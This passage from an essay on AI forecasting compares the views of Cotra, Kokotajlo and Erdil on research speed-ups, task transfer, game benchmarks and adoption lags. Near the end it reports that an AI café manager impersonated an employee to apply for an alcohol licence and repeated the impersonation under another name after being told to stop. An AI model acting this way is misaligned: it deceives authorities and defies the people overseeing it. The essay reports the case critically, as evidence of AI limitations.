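| Two doublings a year (during the sprint) | 4.4 years | 1.1 years |
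| One doubling every two years (after it) | 8.9 years | 1.3 years |

The end of the sprint doubles the wait at the ordinary pace of research, but adds only about two months if research is ten times faster. Kokotajlo similarly guessed that in Davidson's model, AI research would still accelerate rapidly, though somewhat less so, if hardware growth were held constant.

This assumes that researchers do not run out of ideas. Kokotajlo thought many easy and moderately hard improvements remained, along with harder ones that would take human scientists decades but that AI might reach much sooner. It also assumes that today's computers can run a large enough model. He said that if he believed AGI needed at least 100 trillion parameters, he would expect even very fast AI engineers to use up the easy improvements and then stall until bigger computers arrived. Giving up the comparison with the brain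 had therefore shortened his forecast both by lowering his estimate of the computation needed and by removing a reason to expect that a shortage of chips would stop AI-driven research.

The table also leaves out researchers' need for chips to test their ideas. In Erdil's median scenario, software progress slows as growth in computation slows. If the two are linked this way, algorithms could not keep doubling ten times a year after the sprint ended, and the 1.3 years in the bottom row would be far too short.

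### Cotra's higher bar

Cotra agreed that algorithms could still improve a lot, but thought a tenfold speed-up would take more than Kokotajlo supposed. She suspected that each half-step between GPT generations had required hard work on many different problems. Engineers had to find ways to handle long inputs without the computation growing with the square of the length, split training across many chips without leaving much of the hardware idle, and then do much more work to make a usable product. An AI that appears to be doing an engineer's job may speed up only some of this work.

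Simple arithmetic supports her. If AI did half of the work instantly and people did the other half at their old speed, research would go only twice as fast. For a tenfold speed-up, AI would have to eliminate nine tenths of the time research takes.

Cotra expected the tenfold speed-up eventually, and a hundredfold one later. She thought a period of adjustment would come first, in which companies would fit the early systems into their work, the systems would help improve themselves, and people would reorganise their work around them. Kokotajlo also expected stages. In the first, already under way, chatbots were helping engineers work slightly faster. Next, every researcher would have a team of virtual engineers that worked at ten times human speed and occasionally made stupid mistakes. In the last stage, something like a million agents would do the research while people watched.

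Another forecaster compared doubling the speed of AI research to raising AI's economic value from $100 billion a year to $10 trillion. Kokotajlo said how hard the doubling would be depended on when it happened. He thought it would be easy in 2023, because so much spare money and so many easy improvements were available.

### How much faster do programmers work with AI?

Researchers use the term "coding uplift" for the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. In early 2025 it still seemed small. In a comment on Habryka's dialogue, someone who appears to be Cotra mentioned anecdotal gains of 5% to 30% and called it somewhat aggressive to expect a tenfold uplift within a couple of years.

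METR randomly assigned experienced open-source developers to do some tasks with AI and others without it. The models of early 2025 slowed them down. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes new data suggesting that later models speed developers up materially. The estimated speedups ranged from 4% to 20%, but they are probably too low, because developers who found AI most useful were less willing to join a trial in which they might have to work without it.

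Programmers' own estimates are much higher. Anthropic's staff reported roughly a fourfold gain in an April 2026 survey, but people are poor judges of their own productivity gains, and those who build the tools have reason to think well of them. Anthropic has also said that its contributors merge eight times as much code a day as they did before AI. That overstates the gain in research, since people write less important code when writing it becomes easier. In METR's *Notes* (2026), Thomas Kwa argues that, on standard economic assumptions, the eightfold figure still implies that coding agents make individual Anthropic researchers more than twice as productive.

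Kokotajlo's median estimate in mid-2026 was a twofold coding uplift. He expected the excess over one to double about every five months. At that rate, the uplift would reach tenfold 16 months later, in late 2027.

The evidence so far favours Cotra on how high the bar is. Capable coding agents arrived well before anyone measured a tenfold gain, even in programming, which is only part of AI research. Wiblin points out that programming also takes up less of the staff's time as AI takes it over, and that messy long-term work elsewhere in AI research could lag behind by many years. The trend, however, favours Kokotajlo. In about a year, the evidence went from showing a slowdown to showing gains that cautious observers put at around twofold, and AI Futures Project found that coding agents had improved faster than even its own forecasters expected.

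### OpenAI's pretraining record

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the company's record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He proposed that developers use the measure to compare their models and to inform shared safety standards. Two days later, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the data for METR, where Cotra now works, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same unseen sample of OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, then by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast.

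This would have surprised many people a year or two earlier. In early 2025 Kokotajlo said that pretraining seemed to be slowing down, apparently for lack of data, which he had not expected until about GPT-6.

Loss falls when developers use more computation and when they use it better, so the loss curve alone does not give a rate of algorithmic progress to compare with Erdil's one doubling a year. A METR staff member quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thinks that a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research comes from greater efficiency rather than more computation. If so, Kokotajlo was right to attribute so much of the progress to algorithms.

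The jump need not have come from AI speeding up research. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a LessWrong user's running thread, offers a more ordinary explanation. gw suggests that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated human research at once, and enlarged its training runs quickly because it had plenty of unused computing power. OpenAI's own description of a model from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition, fits this account. gw does not insist that it is true, only that METR should have treated it as the default explanation. If it is right, the jump reflects a small compute overhang inside one company and provides no evidence that AI engineers speed up research.

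Loss also leaves out reinforcement learning, as Kaplan (2026) stressed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which published Anthropic's own loss curve in December. GPT-4o and o3 would have almost the same loss. According to Lorica, Anthropic warned that if developers agreed to limit pretraining, they would have an incentive to get more out of reinforcement learning and could use the time to find better training methods. Anthropic evidently thinks research can replace at least some computation.

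### How much of Anthropic's progress comes from AI?

Wiblin reports that, according to Anthropic, its model Claude was writing 80% of the company's code by mid-2026. That share does not measure how much faster the research goes. The pace at which the company's models improve is a more direct measure.

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". To meet it, the company must observe or expect capabilities improving at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to research, and automated research must be a plausible cause. Anthropic said in the filing for its stock market listing that it might be about to meet the threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed it, after reading the public version of an investigation by METR colleagues who had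 been given deep access to the company.

By the formula above, algorithmic progress must become three times faster to double the overall pace on its own if algorithms supply half of the growth, and four times faster if they supply a third. Cotra told Kokotajlo that his factor of ten was a lot. If her reading is correct, Anthropic is a good part of the way there three years later.

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread running since 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist doubts that AI is the cause of the speedup in model improvement. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Coding agents were then too weak to be a plausible cause. Anthropic's models sped up by about the same factor, but not until late 2025. Since each company sped up only once, Anthropic may simply have started large-scale reinforcement learning later.

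The two explanations lead to different expectations for 2027. If reinforcement learning explains Anthropic's acceleration, its pace should level off and stay roughly steady, as OpenAI's did after doubling. If AI-assisted research explains it, each improvement in Claude should speed up the next. Cotra calculated that a simple extrapolation of that kind of compounding leads to superintelligence within a year.

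## Must AI carry skills over to unfamiliar tasks before it can transform the economy?

In Habryka's dialogue, Cotra thought language models had nothing like the human capacity for task transfer, which means applying what one has learned on some tasks to very different ones. She borrowed Yudkowsky's example that human brains evolved while people hunted antelope on the savannah, yet the same kind of brain can build rockets and run companies. Models already transferred skills better than sceptics had expected in 2020, and bigger models did it better than small ones. Erdil agreed that models still fell far short of humans, and neither of them expected a large improvement within a few years, but their median forecasts were 27 years apart.

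### Learning during the task

Someone who moves to an unfamiliar job has to learn it while doing it. The closest equivalent in a language model is in-context learning, or learning from material in the current session without retraining. Kokotajlo asked why in-context learning needed to get much better, since GPT-4 seemed far ahead of GPT-3.

Cotra replied that people had overrated in-context learning from the start. In a typical demonstration, GPT-3 was given a few English sentences with their French translations, then translated a new one. It already knew both languages, so it had learned only that the task was to translate. GPT-4 seemed able to pick up the rules of a party game, though it might have known the game from its training data. She thought GPT-4 was still well below human level at this kind of learning, though many of its coding skills were above human level. She suspected this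 weakness was also why the agents tested by the group now called METR failed at chores such as setting up a Bitcoin wallet.

She did not think the first transformative AI would have to learn as efficiently as a person, because she saw two ways to compensate. Training gives a model extensive knowledge of human disciplines, which she called its "ancestral memory", so it has less to learn on the job. Developers can also get a model to reason aloud about the lessons of its experience and store them to look up later. Both take extra work, so she forecast later dates because of weak in-context learning, but she did not rule out transformative AI.

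She said much the same about robustness to strange or hostile inputs, which worried her. Kokotajlo thought robustness was improving and asked whether she had data on how fast, but she had no clear trend to give him. His example of an agent that recovered poorly from its mistakes was ChaosGPT, a deliberately malicious agent built on GPT-4 that achieved only some funny tweets.

Cotra's argument here depended more on how near the forecast date was than on robustness. If a forecast is only four years away, she said, uncertainty about any obstacle pushes the date later, because there is little room for it to move earlier. Another participant asked why this did not apply equally to a twenty-year forecast. Cotra answered that there are many more examples of big, difficult changes across a society taking twenty years than taking four. This is an equally good reason to doubt Kokotajlo's median whether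 robustness is a major problem or a minor one.

Erdil gave GPT-4's reported failure at noughts and crosses as an example of an odd weakness. It surprised him because the full solution to the game could well be in the model's training data. Another participant blamed the text format, which turns a two-dimensional board into a single line of symbols. Two readers tried the game with GPT-4. One got it to play both the normal game and, with a little extra prompting, a reversed version, while the other found that it often missed a winning move.

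Noughts and crosses is a familiar game, so failing at it shows that a model's abilities are uneven but is weak evidence about transfer. The reversed version is a slightly better test of transfer, and GPT-4 could play it adequately.

### Why the same belief led to different dates

Erdil expected the AI of the early 2030s to be very good at some things and strangely incompetent at others, so it would not replace people throughout the economy. Kokotajlo asked what would go wrong if a company used such a system as an engineer. Erdil suggested that it might lose track of a long argument, fail to debug slow and complicated code, or judge poorly which research to pursue. People would have to keep doing those parts of the job. AI would help them, perhaps a lot, but closing the remaining gaps would take decades of ordinary engineering.

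Cotra also expected awkward gaps, and said this was why she found Erdil's future plausible. But developers can train a system specifically for AI research. She said such a system would have instincts for coding, much as a grizzly bear has an instinct for catching salmon. Given a body, the system would not quickly learn to hunt antelope, whereas a prehistoric baby brought up today could learn to code. The system could still speed up AI research enormously, and she expected the faster research to produce strong transfer within a few years. She therefore saw strong transfer as a result of transformative AI rather than a requirement for it.

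Even if skills don't carry over between jobs, the time needed to automate remote work could depend heavily on how much AI speeds up its own development. Suppose, hypothetically, that remote work consists of 100 kinds of job with no transfer between them, and that developers train AI for one at a time, taking half a year for each. Training AI for all of them would take 50 years. If developers started with AI research, and the resulting AI made all later training ten times faster, they would finish in under six years. If that AI could do only part of a researcher's job and made later training only 25% faster, they would need about 40 years.

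The disagreement became clear near the end of the session, when the participants discussed a stage of Kokotajlo's scenario in which AI does nearly all of one company's AI research. Erdil gave a 95% chance of AGI by 2027 if that happened. This surprised Cotra, who had expected him to agree with her that an AI might do such research by itself and still be unable to do everything else. Erdil explained that he had pictured an AI that could do all the work of running the company. If it could do only the research, his probability would be far below 95%, and he might hardly change his forecast. Cotra, by contrast, had said earlier that perhaps she should be "obsessed" with predicting when AI could replace research engineers, because progress after that would be very fast.

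Kokotajlo agreed with Cotra that the first such systems would probably resemble her grizzly bears, but he thought people could put them to work much sooner. The faults on Erdil's list already existed in 2023. Kokotajlo expected them to shrink quickly and did not think they would slow research much in the meantime, since an AI with no research taste can still do the engineering.

Kokotajlo did think some kind of learning was necessary. A reader commented that language models lacked long-term memory and could not work by exploring and revising, as a week-long software project requires. The reader thought existing remedies, such as letting a model look up stored text, were too rigid for messy real work. Kokotajlo conceded that AGI would require progress on both problems. He expected significant progress within one to three years, and said that if none had come after four, he would admit he had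 been totally wrong about something. His forecast therefore required AI to sustain work on a long project without requiring it to master an unrelated one.

Erdil said he would give dates more like Cotra's if AI showed strong transfer, because that would fill the gaps that kept it from replacing people. Cotra would shift to dates like Kokotajlo's, because she would no longer expect larger models or more "schlep", the participants' word for the tedious practical work of making a system useful, to be necessary. Kokotajlo already thought the gaps would cause little delay, so he had little reason to change his dates if they disappeared.

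### The video-game test

Cotra suggested a demonstration that might change Erdil's mind. Developers would train an AI to learn new games by repeatedly giving it one it had never seen and rewarding it according to its score. The training might include platform games, point-and-click adventures and visual novels. They would then show it a first-person shooter for the first time. Erdil said he would probably "update substantially" towards agreeing with her if the AI played decently after about an hour, as the AI experiences time, and if this happened in 2025.

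Playing a new game well is good evidence of transfer only if the game is really unlike the ones the model was trained on. Kokotajlo's scenario included a model that could play some games decently at the first attempt. Cotra wanted to know how the model had been trained and how far its skills had transferred, on a scale where 100 is the human transition from the savannah to the boardroom. Erdil had assumed that the games would mostly resemble ones the model had seen, so he counted this as only mild evidence of transfer.

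A user of Manifold, a prediction market that runs on play money, turned the test into a question with a deadline at the end of 2025. *Will an AI be able to play a type of video game* requires human-level play after an hour, while Cotra had asked only for decent play. However, it doesn't require the AI to have trained on any other games. A language model that had read a great deal about shooters but never played one would be eligible, though its success would be weaker evidence of transfer. In mid-2025, traders put the chance of an AI passing by the deadline at 26%.

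### How close has AI come?

Google DeepMind's game-playing agents come closest to the setting Cotra described. In 2024, the company tested its first SIMA agent on 600 basic skills, each taking ten seconds at most. An agent trained on several games did almost as well in an unseen game as an agent trained specifically on it. SIMA 2 followed in 2025. Google DeepMind (2026) describes an agent that sees what a player would see, uses an ordinary keyboard and mouse, and plays in a human-like way. Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games* reports that it can handle some games it did not train on.

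SIMA 2 therefore arrived before Cotra's deadline and meets her condition that the game be new. But going from some 3D games to another is a much smaller step than going from visual novels to a shooter. SIMA 2 also follows a person's instructions, whereas Cotra's AI would have to work out for itself how to score.

ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games released in March 2026, is a better test of learning. The games are abstract and turn-based and have no instructions, so players must work out the rules and the goal by exploring. People can solve all of them. In September, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, published *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which gives the model two scores, 62.7% and 99.9%. Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels. It turned what it observed into logical rules and invented a shorthand for planning its moves.

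The two scores differ because of the harness, the software that connects a model to the game. With the standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep. The other harness preserved Astra's reasoning from one move to the next and condensed the record when it grew long. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, credits the higher score to the second harness. About two weeks earlier, NVIDIA (2026) had raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30% to 100% by building a more elaborate agent system around it.

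The higher scores seem fairer for judging transfer, though. A human player also remembers their thinking from a minute ago, and an employer deciding whether AI could do a job would care about the whole system. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) makes a similar case for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved a longstanding open problem in mathematics but did badly at these small puzzles until OpenAI let it keep its reasoning. This resembles the old argument about noughts and crosses, and here the people who blamed the format were largely right.

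Astra meets Cotra's condition of fast learning in an unfamiliar game, about nine months after the date she gave. It less clearly meets her condition about distance. A turn-based puzzle needs no quick reactions, and the designers deliberately made it require only the most basic knowledge. The scores also don't show how many similar puzzles OpenAI used in training, which Cotra had wanted to know about the model in Kokotajlo's scenario.

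AI does worse at a wider range of games. A second Manifold question is whether, by 2028, AI will be able to match an amateur at most computer games when both are new to the game, and then improve at least about a tenth as fast. Traders put this at 47% in April 2026. One of them cited GameWorld, a benchmark on which the best model scored 21% and humans 84%. In a paper summarised in NYU Tandon's *Why AI Still Can’t Beat a New Video Game*, the games and AI researcher Julian Togelius and his colleagues argue that most of AI's famous successes at games came from systems tuned to a single game. They propose a test in which an AI must win the top 100 games on Steam or Apple's App Store, with no training on any of them, in roughly the time a person would take. This is much harder than Cotra's test, which requires only one success.

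### Does practice help?

Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) tested learning over a longer period. The researchers had models play Earthborne Rangers, an obscure card-based game that takes a person two to four hours per playthrough, 10 or 30 times. They supplied the rulebook, encouraged the models to take notes, and told them that only the last fifth of the playthroughs would count.

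GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed almost no improvement. An expert human reaches about 20 of the 21 objectives, far more than any of the models. The models kept taking avoidable damage. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 averaged 2.1 points a round, compared with 0.6 for the expert and 3.5 for random play. The models also experimented very little. Every model used a single one of the 32 broad deck types in at least half of its practice games.

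Cotra had suggested stored notes as a substitute for human-like learning. These models were evidently better at using good notes than at writing them. They had little success with their own notes, but reached 2 to 3.5 more objectives when the researchers gave them an experienced player's advice instead. A later, more detailed guide helped even more.

The same experiment exposes a weakness in the one-hour test. Epoch AI expects that the models' first attempts would beat those of many human beginners, who need a couple of hours to absorb the rules. An AI could therefore play decently after an hour because it started out competent, without having learned anything from playing. Erdil's worry about replacing workers is about what happens later, when the job involves something the AI's training did not cover.

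Astra came out two months after Epoch AI's test and might do better. But models of the tested generation were already speeding up programmers at AI companies in the first half of 2026, even though they failed to learn a board game. Cotra and Kokotajlo had predicted this of specialised systems.

Kokotajlo wrote in 2026 that AI did not yet seem to have true continual learning, the ability to keep acquiring skills from experience after training. Companies were instead updating their models with additional data about once a month. He reported that researchers at Anthropic expected to solve continual learning that year. Monthly updates can correct weaknesses that many customers run into, but they are much less useful when an assistant needs to improve at one customer's unusual job after a week of working on it.

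## How long is the delay between what AI can do and what it is used for?

A model that can do a task in a laboratory may still be years away from doing it in an office. The participants in Habryka's dialogue talked about several causes of delay without clearly separating them:

- **Building a product.** Developers have to connect the model to other software, find out where it fails and make it reliable enough to sell. Much of this is schlep.
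- **Adoption.** Employers have to hear about the product, trust it and reorganise work around it. Until they do, there is a deployment lag, a gap between what AI is able to do and what people widely use it for.
- **Speeding up research.** An AI company may use its own tools long before they make its research much faster.

In an invented example, a developer trains a model in 2030 that has the abilities an insurance claims handler needs. A start-up takes until 2032 to build a system that does the job, and most insurers are using it by 2040. For this job, the answer to the remote-work question is 2032, because the eight years of adoption don't count. A lenient reader might say 2030, since the wording doesn't specify how much further engineering "could" allows for. The research delay matters indirectly, because the sooner the 2030 model speeds up its developer's research, the sooner later models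 can take over other jobs.

### Products that came two years late

Cotra said that AI products in 2023 were about as good as she had naively expected them to be in 2021. A colleague had told her that forecasters on Metaculus, a prediction site, were similarly surprised. She concluded that making things work is slow and painful because reality has a lot of detail. She also suspected that when Kokotajlo saw how someone could build something, he inferred that it was only a few years away.

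Kokotajlo conceded that he had been wrong to assume, for three years, that at least one lab would enthusiastically pursue the fastest route to AGI. He blamed the planning fallacy (people's habit of underestimating how long their plans will take) and too much faith that somebody always seizes an obvious opportunity. He now thought that the main limit on progress over the next five years might be schlep (tedious practical work) and the labs' lack of conviction, rather than compute. He called this a bit scary but didn't explain why. One possible reason is that a company can change its mind much faster than anyone can build a chip factory.

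But he thought the concession should move his forecast by only a few years. Cotra had taken the disappointing products as evidence that an AI engineer was still four orders of magnitude of compute away. Kokotajlo thought they showed only that it takes time to fix problems and find customers. He was willing to bet that if AI progress stopped in 2023 and people just kept building apps, AI would still be producing orders of magnitude more economic value by 2030, though the bet can't be settled because progress didn't stop. When challenged, he admitted that he had made up the "orders of magnitude" figure and that a hundredfold increase might be the upper limit.

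He also had two reasons to think AI research would escape most of the delay. Much of the schlep goes into making something the general public can use, but a lab's own engineers can put up with a rougher tool. Once AI can work as a remote engineer, it can also do much of the remaining schlep itself. Cotra accepted that the labs would have the tools first, but expected the tools to need a lot more work even there.

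In early 2025, the labs may not have been ahead even in using their own tools. Cotra wrote in the comments that her "weird friends" used coding agents far more than the giant AI companies did. Another commenter suggested that the companies were less willing to let agents run freely on their machines.

Programmers adopted AI agents within weeks once the agents were good enough. Wiblin recounts that the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents slop in October 2025, but said two months later that the new ones were transforming his profession. That December, tens of thousands of other programmers were praising Claude Opus 4.5.

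Faster research is harder to demonstrate. Kokotajlo himself predicted in the 2025 comments that AI would probably look able to automate AI research by the end of that year, but might not do such research reliably until about the end of 2027. By the end of 2025, he expected AI to get excellent scores on METR's research engineering problems and write whole papers, though most would be buggy or banal.

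Wiblin gives some reasons why the delay could be longer. An AI researcher told him that some work that took a year during a doctorate a decade ago would now take an afternoon, largely because of shared code. These much better tools have only kept the field moving at roughly the same pace, because the remaining problems are harder.

Anthropic's own measure of its models' capabilities rose by about six months' worth of progress in three months when Claude Mythos Preview appeared. Over the next two months, progress returned to its earlier rate, although the company's researchers were using Mythos heavily. Wiblin thinks the jump probably came from the model's size. Two months is a short time to look for an effect, and Cotra later concluded, from much fuller evidence from inside the company, that AI was dramatically accelerating Anthropic's research.

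### Perfect copies of good workers

Cotra asked Erdil whether perfect digital copies of a productive person would transform the economy. He said they would, but only after a delay, because people wouldn't start using them immediately. His median estimate for the delay was a few years, and he thought it could be as long as a decade.

This thought experiment isolates adoption. A copy of a good accountant already knows how to do the job, can learn a new job as well as the original could, and needs little product development. If such copies still took years to spread, the delay would come from employers.

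Kokotajlo and Cotra then discussed whether ordinary AGI would spread faster than copied people. One argument that it would was that developers could improve AGI to superhuman levels more easily than they could improve the copies. The reply was that the first AGI would probably be quite janky and would improve through ordinary AI research, which the copies could do too.

Erdil's median was so late because he doubted that AI would soon have the necessary abilities, not because of the adoption delay in his answer. The copies would meet the conditions of the remote-work question on the day they became available, before anyone had hired one. Even if the question did include adoption, a decade's delay would account for less than a third of the 36 years between his median and Kokotajlo's.

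He has since given a forecast for an event that does depend on adoption, US economic growth passing 5% a year. According to *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, his median was at least 30 to 35 years away, in about 2055 to 2060. AI has to be in use before it can raise growth, which makes the date later, but growth might pass 5% long before AI could do 99% of remote jobs. The forecast is therefore not an update of his 40-year median for remote work.

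### The missing personal assistant

One early reader of the dialogue thought the public's timelines would shorten dramatically once people could ask an AI to book them a weekend away with their parents on a fixed budget. In early 2025, Cotra wrote that she had "definitely expected" a ready-made agent that could book flights, reserve restaurant tables and shop for simple goods well enough that she would use it. She had thought it would arrive at about the same time as agents that could do half-hour coding tasks, and before agents that could do tasks of an hour or more.

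Instead, agents could already do self-contained programming tasks that took experts several hours, but they were still useless to her. Their progress on such tasks had been almost twice as fast as she expected, which shortened her timeline a lot, while the lack of a useful assistant lengthened it a little. She told Kokotajlo that her timeline would have been the same as his if the assistant had arrived too.

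Cotra counted it as evidence because of how technologies usually develop. People expect a product to be slightly useful to them, and then very useful, long before it is powerful enough to kill them. AI was following that pattern for programmers but not for many other people. Cotra roughly accepted the argument that AI might break the pattern by automating its own research first, but she sympathised with people who felt "gaslit" by it. She had also once dismissed the many sceptics who told her that AI was too unreliable and risky for people to use, but their view now matched her experience. She still used a search engine more than language models because the models made too much up.

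Kokotajlo was still tentatively dismissive. He had never claimed that AI was already reliable, and he expected it to become reliable only after it had automated AI research. In his 2021 scenario, the age of the AI assistant begins at the start of 2026. He had thought that widespread, useful assistants would come only a year or two before superintelligence, because a company whose assistant had been popular for two years should be able to build a version that dramatically sped up its own research. The lack of such assistants in 2024 was therefore roughly what he had predicted.

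Cotra saw that they disagreed about whether working assistants should have appeared in 2024 if superintelligence were coming by 2027. She said that many people strongly believed this, that Kokotajlo hardly believed it at all, and that she was somewhere in the middle.

In an invented example, two people each give superintelligence by 2027 a 50% chance. The first thinks there is an 80% chance of seeing assistants in 2024 if superintelligence is coming by 2027, and a 40% chance if it isn't. When no assistant appears, this person's estimate falls from 50% to 25%. The second person's figures are 45% and 40%, so the same news lowers their estimate only to 48%. Both reasoned correctly, but they started with different views about whether a useful consumer product has to come before superintelligence.

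Other commenters accepted that unreliability would slow AI down and estimated the delay. One thought unreliability would add at most one or two decades before AI became extremely useful, and another put the delay at one to five years.

In January 2026, Cotra gave about an 80% chance that by the end of the year AI would be able to organise a child's birthday party for about 20 guests, including the invitations, the food and the piñata. She gave about 20% to a wedding with 100 guests. When she scored these forecasts in August, in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), she judged that the wedding was clearly still out of reach and that the party was "unclear". AI seemed able to do each part of organising the party, but she could find no example of one doing the whole job. She asked two AI models whether it had happened. One answered that it probably had, without anyone documenting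 it, and the other that it probably hadn't. She leaned towards the second answer. She also thought that an agent might manage the party if somebody spent more effort and money on setting it up than a child's party is worth.

AI progress in mathematics, by contrast, was well ahead of her forecasts. Several AI systems had just achieved perfect scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In 2025 she had been surprised that AI could do difficult technical work before it could handle errands, and this was still true in the second half of 2026.

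### Benchmarks too high, revenue too low

On 13 December 2024, Cotra also made numerical forecasts for 2025 in a survey run by a group called Sage. She later reviewed her answers on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. She had overestimated progress on almost every benchmark. The exception was FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, on which OpenAI's o3 raised the top score from about 2% to 24% a week after she answered.

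She had badly underestimated revenue. She predicted that the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (one month's revenue multiplied by 12) would reach about $17 billion in December 2025, but it reached about $30.5 billion. She noted that people are thought to make the opposite mistakes, underestimating benchmark scores and overestimating real-world usefulness, and she felt she had made them herself in earlier years.

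Part of her revenue error may have come from the survey, which gave a starting figure of about $4.5 billion. A friend who looked into it told her that the true figure for the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Applying her growth factor to that gives about $24 billion, which removes roughly half of the shortfall.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* traces the low starting figure to an OpenAI number from August 2024. It covers all 421 survey respondents, among whom Cotra came third. Their median forecasts were about right on two of the five benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one, so her overestimates were not typical. But their median revenue forecast, $16 billion, was even lower than hers. Half of the respondents expected AI to outperform human workers at every task by 2030, yet as a group they underestimated how soon customers would spend this much on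 AI.

Cotra's revenue forecast again looked too low. Her median for December 2026 was $110 billion, while Wiblin reported in July that OpenAI and Anthropic alone were on track for over $200 billion. Erdil's revenue prediction in the dialogue was also much too low. On capabilities, however, Cotra went from overestimating progress to underestimating it. By early March, she wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) that her January forecasts for software engineering were much too conservative.

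The surge in revenue is compatible with the missing assistant, because revenue can grow very quickly if a minority of customers pay a great deal. Programmers are an obvious example, since AI is unusually good at their work and their time is expensive. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has remarked that models become more impressive at the rate people with short timelines predict, but more useful at the rate people with long timelines predict. Epoch AI concludes that the survey largely supports him, though revenue may be a counterexample.

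### Who uses AI in late 2026?

About a quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Among computing and publishing firms, the share is over 60%. The Culled Criterion, a news site that uses AI to help write its articles, describes Census research from the previous winter in *Census Data Show AI Spreading Inside Firms Before It Shows in Layoffs*. The research found that 18% of firms used AI. Those firms employed 32% of workers, though many of those workers may not have used it themselves. Two thirds of the firms using AI did so mainly to help people with their tasks, and only 2% reported cutting jobs because of it.

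Job losses may come later still. *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that the bank Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs attributed to AI since May 2023. About 1,200 of them came in October 2026, roughly a quarter of the monthly average, so the count was not accelerating. Companies may also delay cuts that AI has made possible. *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026) covers another Goldman analysis, which found that firms have historically waited for downturns to make automation layoffs.

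According to these figures, most American firms still did not use AI four years after ChatGPT appeared, although some industries clearly found it valuable. This fits Erdil's view that people don't immediately adopt useful technology.

The figures can't settle the remote-work question, though. A firm counts as a user whether it drafts the occasional email with AI or has replaced a whole department. Low use could mean that AI can't do the jobs, or that it can but employers aren't using it for them yet. Kokotajlo expected AI to be capable of nearly all work before it was doing that work, so low adoption in 2026 is compatible with his median of 2027.

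A better test is an employer eager to hand over the whole job. Wiblin describes a café in Stockholm and a shop in San Francisco that the company Andon Labs put under AI management. The café's AI manager hired two baristas, arranged the electricity and supervised the staff through a messaging app, which is close to the kind of remote work the forecasters had in mind. It also failed to order food on some days, bought 120 eggs although the café couldn't cook them, and impersonated an employee to apply for an alcohol licence. When told to stop, it tried again under another employee's name. In two months the café sold over $10,000 of coffee and pastries, but its bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000.

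Many cafés run by people fail too, so the losses alone are weak evidence that the AI managed badly. But Andon Labs had removed the usual obstacles to adoption, and the AI still made mistakes that few human managers would make. In mid-2026, at least for this kind of work, the delay was partly due to the AI's own limitations, not just to employers being slow to adopt it.

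## How much should a forecaster allow for the model being wrong?

Erdil's doubts about task transfer and about how much additional computing power would advance AI don't fully explain his late median. He said in Habryka's dialogue that when he put the values he considered plausible into Davidson's model, he got roughly Cotra's answer to the remote-work question. He differed from her mainly because he wasn't sure the model was right. He gave a 50% chance that in 30 years he would look back and think that something like the model had captured all or most of what mattered.

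He thought that was a fairly high credence for one class of models in such an uncertain field. If the model was wrong in an important way, he expected AGI much later, because he saw no other clear route to it. A lot of software progress might provide one, but he found that less convincing.

### How a 13-year median becomes a 40-year median

A forecaster who half-trusts a model should average the probabilities for each date rather than averaging the medians. Erdil did not write out his two distributions, so most of the figures below are assumed. The column for the model being right starts from Cotra's figures, 50% within 13 years and 85% within 40. The column for the model being wrong comes from an invented curve with a median of about 125 years.

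| Years from 2023 | Chance by then if the model is right | Chance by then if it is wrong (assumed) | Average | Erdil's stated figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 50% | 2% | 26% | none |
| 40 | 85% | 15% | 50% | 50% |
| 75 | 95% (assumed) | 33% | 64% | 67% |
| 175 | 99% (assumed) | 61% | 80% | 80% |

The last column comes from Erdil's median and the odds he gave for very long waits. The averages come close to all three figures.

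After 13 years, the average is only 26%, because the possibility that the model is wrong has contributed almost nothing. Most of the probability still needed to reach 50% comes from the slow end of Cotra's distribution, so the average doesn't get there until year 40. Small changes in trust therefore move the median a lot. On the same curves, with no change to the estimates for chips, spending or algorithms, a forecaster who trusted the model at 75% would have a median of about 20 years, and one who trusted it at 25% a median of about 80.

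The match is worse for early dates. Before the participants discussed Kokotajlo's scenario, Cotra gave AGI by 2027 a 20% chance and Erdil gave it 6%. Half of Cotra's 20% is 10%, which is already more than Erdil's figure before adding anything for the possibility that the model is wrong. Perhaps Erdil trusted the model less than he said, or his version of it gave a very early date a lower probability. They may also have meant different things by AGI.

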